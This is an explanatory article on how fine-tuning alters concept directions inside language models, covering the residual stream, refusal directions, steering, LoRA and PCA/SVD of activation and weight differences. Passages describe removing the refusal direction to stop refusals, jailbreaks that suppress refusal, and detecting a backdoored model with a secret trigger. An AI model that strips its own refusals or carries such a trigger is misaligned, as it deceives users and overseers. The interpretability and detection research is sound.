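# How fine-tuning changes concept directions in language models

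## Concept directions, the residual stream and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (roughly a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers, which developers set in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, fits the weights to a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights in shorter stages so that the model answers questions, keeps to a style or declines certain requests. While the model runs, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, and many concepts appear to correspond to directions in the space of such lists. How fine-tuning changes those directions is an open question in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally.

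Refusal is the most familiar case. A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, so if asked for help with something dangerous, it may well provide it. Developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions and to be safe. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) describes the result as a model that obeys benign requests and refuses harmful ones. Since the request is the same before and after fine-tuning, the difference has to lie in what the network computes from it. The natural place to look is the vector that carries intermediate results from layer to layer.

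### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Neither of them overwrites what came before. Each computes an update and adds it to a running vector, one per token position, and the next component works from the sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream. Written out as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give it, the stream after layer $\ell$ on an input $x$ is

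$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \big[\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}(x)) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k(x))\big]$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for each token, and $h'_k$ is the stream after layer $k$'s attention module has added its output. The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before it enters each component. An activation is the value of the stream at one layer and one token position, for one input.

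Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays there until a later layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads cancel earlier outputs this way. An unusual activation at layer 20 may therefore come from layer 3.

The MLPs also have to share the residual stream's dimensions. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. By the middle of a 50-layer model, the MLPs that have already written to it contain about 100 neurons for each of its dimensions.

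The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would give a model with identical behaviour. Two networks trained separately can therefore represent the same concept along unrelated directions. Fine-tuning avoids most of this problem because the fine-tuned model starts with the base model's weights, and hence its coordinates. This is why it makes sense to subtract one model's activation from the other's.

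### Concepts as directions

If single coordinates carry no meaning, concepts may instead correspond to directions, which are fixed mixtures of all the coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode concepts this way. If a concept has direction $\phi$, the projection $\phi^\top h(x)$ should roughly measure how strongly the concept is present in the activation, and adding more of $\phi$ should push the model's output toward the concept. In an old example from word embeddings, the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

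In the strong form of the hypothesis, an activation is a weighted sum of such directions, $h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, with weights that depend on the input. In the weak form, only some concepts work like this. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak form. Simple linear classifiers can read many concepts off activations, and adding single directions changes behaviour in the expected way. They also list a fair number of counterexamples, including concepts that lie on curved surfaces and computations that depend on nonlinear interactions, and they treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. These exceptions can distort counts of directions, because a method that detects only straight lines will count one curved concept as several.

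A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The usual measure of how closely two directions align is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, its typical size is about 0.016. Superposition is the hypothesis that models use nearly perpendicular directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions.

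Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. They trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features into a shorter vector and then reconstruct the list. With five features, two dimensions and features that were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important features on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, the network began to store extra ones in directions that were not perpendicular, at first in opposed pairs where one feature's vector is the negative of another's. Networks with twenty features in five dimensions, or eighty in twenty, behaved similarly. A purely linear network stored only as many features as it had dimensions. The networks that showed superposition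 had a nonlinear output step, which can filter out small amounts of noise.

The stored directions overlap a little, so one active feature makes others look slightly active too. The benefit of storing features this way outweighs that noise only because sparse features are seldom active at the same time.

The idea that large language models also use superposition is popular but not settled. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which this happened even though there were enough neurons for every feature. If large language models do use superposition, a change along one direction slightly changes the readings along many others, so a small change in the reading for one concept after fine-tuning is weak evidence that training acted on that concept.

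### Difference of means and the refusal direction

The simplest way to estimate a concept direction is to average. Take a set of inputs that have the concept and a set that lack it, record the activations at the same layer and token position, and subtract one mean from the other:

$$\mathbf{r}_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{with}}\,[h_\ell(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{without}}\,[h_\ell(x)]$$

Topic, length and wording vary within both sets. If the sets match well on these, subtracting the means cancels them and leaves whatever differs systematically between the sets. Arditi and colleagues applied this difference of means to chat models, with harmful instructions in one set and harmless ones in the other.

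Two sets of prompts may differ systematically in more than one way. For example, harmful instructions differ from harmless ones in harmfulness and in whether the model is about to refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises later work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separated the two. They took a harmfulness direction from the instruction itself and a refusal direction from the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) suppressed the refusal, but the model still internally represented the request as harmful.

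An average difference is only a correlation, so researchers use two interventions to test whether the model uses the direction. Steering tests whether the direction is enough to produce the behaviour. It adds a multiple of a vector $v$ to the activations while the model runs, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction by removing the part of each activation that lies along it. For a direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ of length 1, $h$ becomes $h - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top h)\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$.

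Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, with little effect on its other abilities. Adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions.

This is strong evidence that the direction has causal influence, but weaker evidence for other claims about it. Adding a vector can affect several features at once, or affect the output through a path the model does not normally use. Other directions may also work. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later described cones of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing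 and over-refusing.

None of this shows whether pretraining or safety training created the refusal direction, because a finished chat model could have the same direction in either case.

### Reading a direction: the logit lens and sparse autoencoders

A direction is a list of thousands of numbers, and researchers have to work out what it represents. One method that takes little compute is the logit lens. To choose the next token, a model multiplies its final activation by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, $W_U h_\ell$, and shows which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. The multiplication works on any vector of the right length, including a concept direction or the difference between two models' activations. If words of apology scored highest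 for a direction, one would suspect that it represents refusal.

The suspicion would still need testing. Barez and colleagues note that middle layers may arrange information in a quite different format from the one the last layer uses, so the top tokens can be misleading or look like nonsense. They also note that a readable list does not show that the model uses its contents. A variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. This helps with the mismatch but also pulls the reading toward the model's final prediction and can hide the steps in between.

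Both difference of means and the logit lens start from a direction or activation that a researcher has picked out. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces its own candidates. It is a small separate network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of scores $z$, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds $h$ as a sum of directions weighted by those scores. In the standard version, training minimises

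$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises large or numerous scores, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each entry in the resulting dictionary is a latent, which has its own direction and a score on every input. People or other models then name a latent by looking at the texts on which it scores highest.

The names given to latents are guesses, and the dictionary is one of many possible decompositions. A latent that appears only in the fine-tuned model may be an old feature whose direction has changed, rather than a feature that training introduced. Barez and colleagues warn that concept directions can rotate during fine-tuning, and that dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish these two cases.

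### Kinds of fine-tuning

"Fine-tuning" covers several procedures, and they supply the model with different kinds of information.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to predict good answers to prompts, token by token. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but the data are narrower. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one judged better, and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These procedures overlap, since reinforcement learning from human feedback typically uses a scorer trained on preference pairs. One difference relevant to concept directions is that supervised examples can contain text the model would hardly ever have written, while reinforcement learning mostly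 strengthens behavior the model already shows at least some of the time.

A commercial chat model has usually gone through more than one of these. "Base model" here means the network before the training under study, so it may already be a chat model.

Many experiments also save on computation by not training the full weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small addition to it, so that the model runs with

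$$W + BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 8$, that means about 65,000 trainable numbers in place of nearly 17 million. If the matrix writes directly into the residual stream and nothing earlier has changed, the effect on the stream is easy to state. Kowsar, Medri and colleagues (2026), in *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest*, write it as $h_{\text{ft}}(x) = h_0(x) + BAx$, with $x$ as the input to that matrix and $h_0$ now standing for the frozen model's activation. The added term is always a mixture of the $r$ columns of $B$, so this one matrix can add at most $r$ directions.

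A small $r$ does not guarantee a small change in the activations, because in practice people adapt many matrices at once, and later layers transform what earlier ones have added. Kowsar and colleagues similarly argue that restricting the directions of the weight update does not by itself keep the readings of other concepts from changing. They added two penalties to LoRA training of Llama-3.1-8B. One kept the update close to the task's own SAE directions, and the other kept a chosen set of other latents near their old values. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 43.5 after training with these penalties, compared with 27.6 after plain LoRA.

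### Three views of the change

Researchers disagree about how fine-tuning changes the directions inside a model. Some think it adds new directions, so that a model that has learned to refuse represents something the base model had no direction for. Others think it reuses existing directions, so that harmful requests now activate a refusal direction that formed in pretraining. A third view is that fine-tuning mostly adds nearly the same vector on every input. This makes the model more likely to refuse in general, while the older directions still separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

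## What a weight change can do to a direction

Fine-tuning changes the values in a model's weight matrices but not their shapes, so the residual stream keeps the same number of dimensions. Every direction in the fine-tuned model therefore already existed in the base model's residual stream space. A "new direction" can only be one that newly carries information, because activations now vary along it with some concept, or one that newly affects behaviour, because later layers now respond to it. Either change can happen without the other. For example, a base model may already represent a concept along a direction that no later layer uses, and fine-tuning may change only the later layers so that they use it.

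### A rank-one update

The simplest weight change is the product of one column vector and one row vector, $\Delta W = b a^\top$. If the matrix receives the input $x$, its output after training is

$$(W + b a^\top)x = Wx + b\,(a^\top x)$$

Since $a^\top x$ is a single number, $a$ determines which inputs trigger the change and how strongly, and $b$ determines the direction of the change. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) calls $a$ the read vector and $b$ the write vector. Flipping the sign of both gives the same update, so the sign of $b$ can be interpreted only with the sign of $a^\top x$ on the inputs of interest. A LoRA update of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ such products, and an update to the full matrix is a longer sum of the same kind.

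Which of the two vectors is a direction in the residual stream depends on the matrix. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) uses the name "residual writers" for the output matrix of attention and the "down" matrix of the MLP, because both project back into the stream. For these, $b$ is a residual-stream direction. An MLP's "up" matrix takes the stream as its input, so there $a$ is the residual-stream direction and $b$ is a pattern over the MLP's neurons. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction* gives the resulting change to the stream for an up matrix as

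$$\Delta h = (a^\top x)\; W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot b\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The paper treats $b$ alone as fixing the content of the change. That is only approximately right, because the gate term also depends on $x$ and can turn the written vector somewhat from one input to the next.

### When the update becomes a constant shift

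Split the input into its average over many texts and the remainder, $x = \mu + \tilde{x}$. The added vector splits in the same way:

$$b\,(a^\top x) = (a^\top \mu)\,b + (a^\top \tilde{x})\,b$$

The term with $\mu$ is identical for every input. When it is much larger than the term with $\tilde{x}$, the update adds almost the same vector whatever the text is about.

This condition is easy to meet, because residual-stream activations do not scatter evenly around zero. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computed an average activation for each token type in GPT-2 and Gemma-2. In the last layer of GPT-2, the centre of these averages was 379 units from the origin, and a typical token's average was only about 0.3 times that distance from the centre. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, the ratio was 0.6 to 0.7. Single activations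 will scatter more than these averages, because averaging over contexts removes some variation. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that 169 last-token activations for demographic groups shared a direction. The length of their mean was 0.95 times their mean length, a ratio that would be 1 if they all pointed the same way. Those inputs were all on one subject, which probably raises the figure.

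Training can also produce an update whose $a$ is perpendicular to $\mu$, in which case the constant term vanishes and the update responds only to how inputs differ. Both cases seem to occur. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found adapters that behave much like a constant vector, while *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) found adapters that respond to particular tokens. Ward and colleagues trained rank-one updates on all the attention and MLP matrices of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 reasoning traces from another model. The updates recovered 73–90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks. Each of the 448 updates yields one number, $a^\top x$, per token. For one update, this number was consistently large on the word "Wait", and for another, on single-letter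 variables in mathematics. A language model judged about 22% of the updates to have a single clear meaning, and attempts to steer with the directions were inconclusive, so the experiment shows that $a^\top x$ can vary a lot between tokens but not that each update corresponds to a concept.

After a rank-one update to a residual writer, every added vector is a multiple of $b$ by construction, so finding that these vectors are parallel is not evidence that the shift is constant. Establishing that also requires checking that $a^\top x$ keeps its sign and roughly its size across inputs.

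A constant shift $b$ has the same effect as adding a bias term to the layer, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes steering vectors this way. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out that if $b$ is a multiple of an existing concept direction, fine-tuning is steering along that direction. So two views of fine-tuning, that it mostly adds a constant vector and that it reuses existing directions, can both be true of the same model.

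### Downstream of several adapted layers

Kowsar and colleagues note that the formula holds only to first order for matrices that do not write directly into the residual stream. It also treats the input $x$ as fixed, but adapting earlier layers changes $x$.

Two layers are enough to see the problem. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be what the old weights of layers 1 and 2 add to the stream, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ the extra that the new weights add when given the same state. Both models start from $h_0$, so after layer 1 they differ by $\delta_1 = g_1(h_0)$. After layer 2 they differ by

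$$\delta_2 = \delta_1 + \big[f_2(h_1 + \delta_1) - f_2(h_1)\big] + g_2(h_1 + \delta_1)$$

The term $\delta_1$ carries over unchanged. The bracketed term is the old weights' response to an altered input, and because $f_2$ is nonlinear, it can point in directions that no weight update directly produced. The term with $g_2$ is the new contribution of layer 2, computed from a state the base model does not reach on this input. In a model with thirty or more layers, these effects compound.

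*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) applies the same split to whole models. At each layer, the researchers run the old and new weights on the fine-tuned model's state and call the difference between the two outputs the fine-tuning component. The split is exact, but the components do not sum to the activation difference, because the sum omits the bracketed terms, which are the old layers' responses to changed inputs. The upper bound on the final difference contains a factor $(1 + K)^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $K$ measures how sharply the old layers can respond to a changed input. The bound allows differences to grow quickly with depth but does not show that they do. In Llama 2 7B, as the researchers put more examples of refusals before a harmless question, the relative size of the fine-tuning components rose while the relative difference between the models' final states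 at first fell.

A linear approximation can still be useful. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, scale an adapter by a strength $s$ and differentiate a later activation at $s = 0$:

$$h'(x, s) \approx h(x) + s\,\frac{\partial h'}{\partial s}(x, 0)$$

The derivative includes the effects that pass through intermediate layers. The error of the first-order approximation depends on the second derivatives and on $s^2$, and it need not be small at $s = 1$, which corresponds to the fine-tuned model. The derivative also depends on $x$. Kunda and colleagues average it over a dataset to obtain one steering vector, which is a fair summary only if the derivative varies little between inputs.

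### Five outcomes

For a given concept, layer and token position, fine-tuning can have five kinds of effect. A model may show several at once.

| Outcome | What happens | Observation that would mark it |
|---|---|---|
| New concept on an unused direction | Inputs with the concept gain a component along a direction that carried little before | A classifier can read the concept from the fine-tuned model's activations but not from the base model's |
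| Old direction with a new or stronger trigger | The direction stays put, but more inputs activate it, or the same inputs activate it more | Projections onto the base model's direction rise on particular inputs, and steering the base model along it produces the behaviour |
| Rotated direction | The concept remains but lies along a different direction | Both models separate the concept, but their difference-of-means vectors have a cosine clearly below 1 |
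| Unchanged direction, read differently | Later layers respond differently to the same activation | Inserting the same activation into both models gives different outputs |
| Constant shift | Every input gains nearly the same vector | The activation difference is about the same on unrelated texts |

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du et al., 2025) compared directions using cosine similarity and a transfer test. The truthfulness direction was very similar in base and post-trained models, and interventions with it transferred. The refusal direction differed and transferred poorly from base to post-trained models. The transfer test is useful because a low cosine does not imply that information has been lost. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared models before and after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Classifiers trained separately on each model still worked at layers where their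 learned vectors pointed in different directions. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since many vectors can separate the same two classes. A sensible control is to measure the cosine between the vectors of two classifiers trained on separate halves of one model's data.

A concept's direction can also change between layers of the same model. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed 17 concepts through the layers of 29 models, with no fine-tuning between measurements. Across the layers where a model assembles a concept, the directions at the start and end had a mean cosine of only 0.285. Comparisons between two models therefore have to use the same layer. Even then, if fine-tuning made a concept form two or three layers later, the delay could look like a rotation.

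*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that the models' raw activations stayed closely aligned through substantial training. This supports using shared coordinates, but it doesn't show that every concept direction stayed the same. All activations share a large mean, which would keep their cosine similarities high even if some concept directions had moved.

Rotating the whole stream matters only if the weights that read it do not rotate to match. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows that the model's function changes in that case. According to *ARO* (2026), an exact match requires the same rotation in the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning seems unlikely to produce such a match by accident.

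A change in how a layer reads a direction is harder to recognise. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small changes to an MLP's weights with small changes to its input. For the matrices that read the residual stream, changing the weights by $\Delta W$ has the same effect as changing the activation by $\Delta h$ whenever $(\Delta W)h = W\,\Delta h$. (Changes to the down matrix add a term that a small shift of the input cannot generally reproduce.) A layer's output alone therefore cannot show whether the activation changed or the weights that read it did. Telling these apart requires inspecting the activation or swapping it.

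*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) did both. It tested six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions on judging whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Linear classifiers trained on one version's activations at the tokens of the text worked almost as well on the other version, with an average loss of at most 0.15 in $d'$, a measure of sensitivity for which 0 is chance. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, the average loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. In two models with intermediate checkpoints, Laubrock also swapped activations between the base model and its supervised fine-tuned version at layer 16 of 32. Swapping them at the positions after the text transferred most or all of the difference in answers between the versions, while swapping them at the text tokens left the answers almost unchanged.

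This is roughly what we would expect if the text's representation stayed the same and later positions read it differently. The classifier evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because most classifiers at the text tokens already had the maximum score and could reveal a loss mainly on short chat messages. In one of the two models, the text activations in lower layers did carry part of the change. The label also depends on the position, since the activations at the end of the prompt have changed to include the result of the new reading.

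Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, uses a more general test that runs all four combinations of early activations and late layers from the base and fine-tuned models. Zhou measured the margin, in logits (the scores before conversion to probabilities), by which each combination favoured the fine-tuned model's next token over the base model's. On mathematics prompts, the late layers of OpenMath2, a mathematics fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B, raised this margin by 3.43 with the base model's early activations and 3.28 with OpenMath2's own, so their effect hardly depended on the early change. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned late layers raised the margin by an average of 0.76 with the base model's activations and 2.44 with the tuned model's, so their effect depended heavily on the early change. Fitting the best overall rotation between the models'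 activations barely altered this gap. The test splits a model at a chosen layer, and the layers after the split write to the activations as well as read from them, so a large effect on base activations does not prove that only the reading changed.

### A three-dimensional example

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and that, before training, a concept adds $(2,0,0)$ to the activation. After training it adds $(2,1,0)$, and every input, with or without the concept, also gains $(0,0,3)$. If inputs without the concept start at the origin, the activations are:

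| | Without the concept | With the concept | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | $(0,0,0)$ | $(2,0,0)$ | $(2,0,0)$ |
| Fine-tuned model | $(0,0,3)$ | $(2,1,3)$ | $(2,1,0)$ |
| Activation difference | $(0,0,3)$ | $(0,1,3)$ | |

The constant shift is the largest change here, but it cancels out of the difference of means. Comparing only concept directions would therefore not reveal it, although it would dominate an SVD of the raw activation differences.

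The shift is the same vector on every input, but it can still change behaviour selectively, depending on whether the concept is present. Suppose a later layer triggers a refusal when the first and third coordinates sum to more than 4. Before training, the sum is 2 for an input with the concept, and the model answers. After training, the sum is 5 and the model refuses. For an input without the concept, the sum after training is only 3, so the model still answers.

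The cosine between the old and new concept directions is

$$\frac{(2,0,0)\cdot(2,1,0)}{2 \times \sqrt{5}} = \frac{4}{2\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.89$$

One researcher could report that the direction rotated by about 27 degrees and grew 12% longer, and another that training left the old direction intact, with its old strength of 2, and added a second direction, $(0,1,0)$, with strength 1. Both would be correct. A rank-one update with $a = (\tfrac{1}{2},0,0)$ and $b = (0,1,0)$, applied to the base activation, would produce this change, so "added" is a natural description, but the resulting concept direction is still rotated. A classifier that used only the first coordinate before training would still work perfectly afterward.

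A third possible description is that training connected an existing direction to new inputs. This would apply if the second coordinate already represented something in the base model, such as apology. The table of activations can't rule this out because it covers only one concept, but testing the base model on apologetic text could.

### What experiments can separate

Experiments can test whether "rotated" or "added" is the better word only if the two parts can vary separately. One could look for inputs that raise the second coordinate without the first, or ablate each in turn. If ablating the second coordinate removes one behaviour and leaves another intact, it makes sense to count two directions. If a later layer reads only the combination $2h_1 + h_2$, ablating the second coordinate lowers that value from 5 to 4, and ablating the first lowers it from 5 to 1. These results fit a single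 rotated direction equally well. If the parts always occur together and later layers use them together, "rotated" and "added" are two descriptions of the same change.

The other distinctions are easier to test. Researchers can separate a constant shift from a change tied to a concept by measuring the mean activation difference between the two models on unrelated text, subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's activations, and checking whether the behaviour survives. They can test for reuse of an old direction in the base model alone, by finding what activates the direction there and steering along it. A positive result is good evidence for reuse, but a negative result is weaker evidence for a new concept, because the base model may represent the concept at another layer or in a nonlinear form. To test whether later layers read a direction differently, researchers can use cross-model activation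 patching, which *Weight Patching* (2026) defines as inserting the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model's run on the same input. Patching each model's activations into the other can show whether a behaviour depends on the activations at the patched layer and position or on the weights after them.

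## How PCA and SVD measure the change

Unlike the three-dimensional example, where every change lay along one of the axes and the concept was known in advance, a real model has a residual stream with thousands of dimensions. Training changes activations along arbitrary mixtures of these dimensions, and researchers often don't know which concepts to look for. Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD) find the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without needing labels. Researchers used these methods on neural networks before deep learning. Barez and colleagues mention that Elman (1991) applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it read a sentence word by word.

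### PCA and SVD

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, illustrate PCA with 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, each described by nine measurements. Each tooth is a point in a nine-dimensional space. A tooth that is large on one measurement is usually large on others, so the points spread out more in some directions than in others. PCA finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. For the teeth, the first direction accounted for 78.8% of the variance and the second for 16.7%. All nine measurements had the same sign in the first direction, so Jolliffe and Cadima interpreted it as overall size. The second contrasted length with height and width, which they interpreted as shape.

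SVD is the calculation that usually produces these directions. It writes any matrix $D$ as a sum of simple terms:

$$D = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each term is a column vector times a row vector, like the rank-one weight update. The left singular vectors $u_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the right singular vectors $v_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the size of the term. If each row of $D$ is one data point, $v_i$ is a direction in the space of the data, and the entries of $\sigma_i u_i$ are the positions of the data points along that direction. Keeping only the first $k$ terms gives the rank-$k$ matrix closest to $D$ in squared error.

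PCA subtracts the average row of a matrix from every row, a step called centring, and then takes the SVD of the result. Some fields use "SVD" for the version without centring, so readers can't tell from the name alone which one a study used. The sign of a component is arbitrary, just as flipping the signs of both vectors in a rank-one update leaves the update unchanged.

### From two models to a list of components

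Applied to fine-tuning, the procedure is:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same $n$ inputs, and record the activations at one layer. Some studies use only the last token of each input, while others use every token.
2. Subtract, to get an activation difference $\delta_i = h_{\text{ft}}(x_i) - h_{\text{base}}(x_i)$ for each input.
3. Stack the differences as the rows of a matrix $D$, with one column per dimension of the residual stream.
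4. Either centre the matrix, by subtracting the mean difference $\bar\delta$ from every row, or leave it as it is.
5. Compute the SVD. The right singular vectors are the principal components, and component $i$ accounts for a share $\sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ of the variation.

The effective rank is the number of components needed to reach a chosen share $\tau$:

$$k_\tau = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} \ge \tau\right\}$$

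$\tau$ has no correct value. Jolliffe and Cadima describe 70% as a common but subjective cut-off, while Nakamura (2026) uses 95% in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*. The number of inputs also limits the effective rank, because $n$ centred rows can have at most $n-1$ components. Nakamura used 200 prompts per set, so no centred effective rank could exceed 199, even though the residual streams had 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions.

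Nakamura stacks the inputs as columns instead of rows, so the directions in the residual stream are the left singular vectors instead of the right ones. Comparing "the top singular vector" across papers therefore requires checking whether each paper stacks its inputs as rows or columns.

### What centring changes

Suppose half the inputs in the three-dimensional example contain the concept. Then half the rows of $D$ are $(0,0,3)$, the constant shift alone, and the other half are $(0,1,3)$, the shift plus the concept's new component.

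Without centring, the top component is about $(0, 0.17, 0.99)$ and accounts for 97% of the variation. It lies about 10° from the constant shift and within 0.3° of the mean difference, $(0, 0.5, 3)$. The mean difference includes half of the concept's new component because half the inputs have the concept. With centring, the rows become $(0,-0.5,0)$ and $(0,0.5,0)$, and a single component, exactly $(0,1,0)$, accounts for all the variation.

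Some analysts skip centring and discard the first component, assuming it is the mean. In the example, this would leave $(0, 0.99, -0.17)$, which is 10° away from the right answer. Kim and You (2023) prove in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* that the first uncentred component must lie close to the mean if the mean is long compared with the spread around it. But the other components match those of a centred analysis only when the mean is parallel to the first centred component.

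Centring makes sense if the question is how the change differs between inputs. If the question is whether fine-tuning adds a constant shift, centring removes the evidence. It is easy to report both. The share of the variation that is due to the mean is

$$\frac{\|\bar\delta\|^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2}$$

which is 9.25/9.5, or 97%, in the example. A centred SVD then describes the remaining 3%.

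Centring can change the effective rank a great deal. Nakamura compared three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with their base models on harmful requests, matching the chat formatting because a mismatch inflates the count. Averaged over layers, 12 to 17 components accounted for 95% of the variation without centring, and 76 to 80 with it. The count rises even though the change itself is no more complicated, because removing a large mean shrinks the total variation, and many small components that were previously negligible are then needed to reach 95% of what remains.

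### Differences, maps and weights

Researchers also apply SVD to two other matrices, and the results are not interchangeable with those for activation differences.

One is a fitted linear map. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, look for the matrix $M$ and vector $c$ that best predict the new activation from the old one:

$$h_{\text{ft}}(x) \approx M h_{\text{base}}(x) + c$$

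If training changed nothing, $M$ would be the identity matrix $I$, so they decompose $M - I$. The vector $c$ absorbs any constant shift, much as centring does. For the rest, the SVD gives

$$(M - I)\,h = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i\,(v_i^\top h)$$

The right singular vectors are the input directions that trigger the change, and the left singular vectors are the directions in which the change points, like the read and write vectors of a rank-one update. In the example, the smallest map that fits has the right singular vector $(1,0,0)$, the concept's old direction, and the left singular vector $(0,1,0)$, its new component.

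Pan and colleagues take the right singular vectors as their components. As the formula is written, these are the directions in the base model's activations that produce the largest changes, but the activations may move in other directions. They describe their effective rank as the number of components needed to explain a share of the variance in the shift, but the squared singular values of $M - I$ measure variance only if the base activations vary equally in all directions, which they don't. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models and found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the activation variance in the middle layers. If activations hardly vary along a direction, a large singular value for that direction would have little effect in practice.

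The other matrix is the weight difference, $\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}$. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) applies SVD to it for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, and uses the left singular vectors as directions to monitor. This requires no inputs, which helps if the behaviour of interest is rare. In the example, the variance due to the concept's new component is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of inputs with the concept. It is 0.25 if half the inputs have the concept and about 0.01 if one in a hundred does, so in a real model other variation could easily exceed it.

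Zhong and Raghunathan compared PCA and SVD on a model with a backdoor, which refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. PCA of the model's activations separated prompts with the trigger from those without when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but failed with 10. A direction from the SVD of the weight difference separated them cleanly. That direction was only the twelfth-largest for its matrix, so checking only the largest would have missed it.

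| Matrix | Right singular vectors | Left singular vectors | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, one input per row | Directions of change in the residual stream | How far each input moved along them | The chosen inputs |
| Fitted map minus identity | Old directions that trigger the change | Directions in which the change points | The chosen inputs and the quality of the linear fit |
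| Difference of one weight matrix | Inputs to that matrix that trigger the change | Changes in that matrix's output | The weights only |

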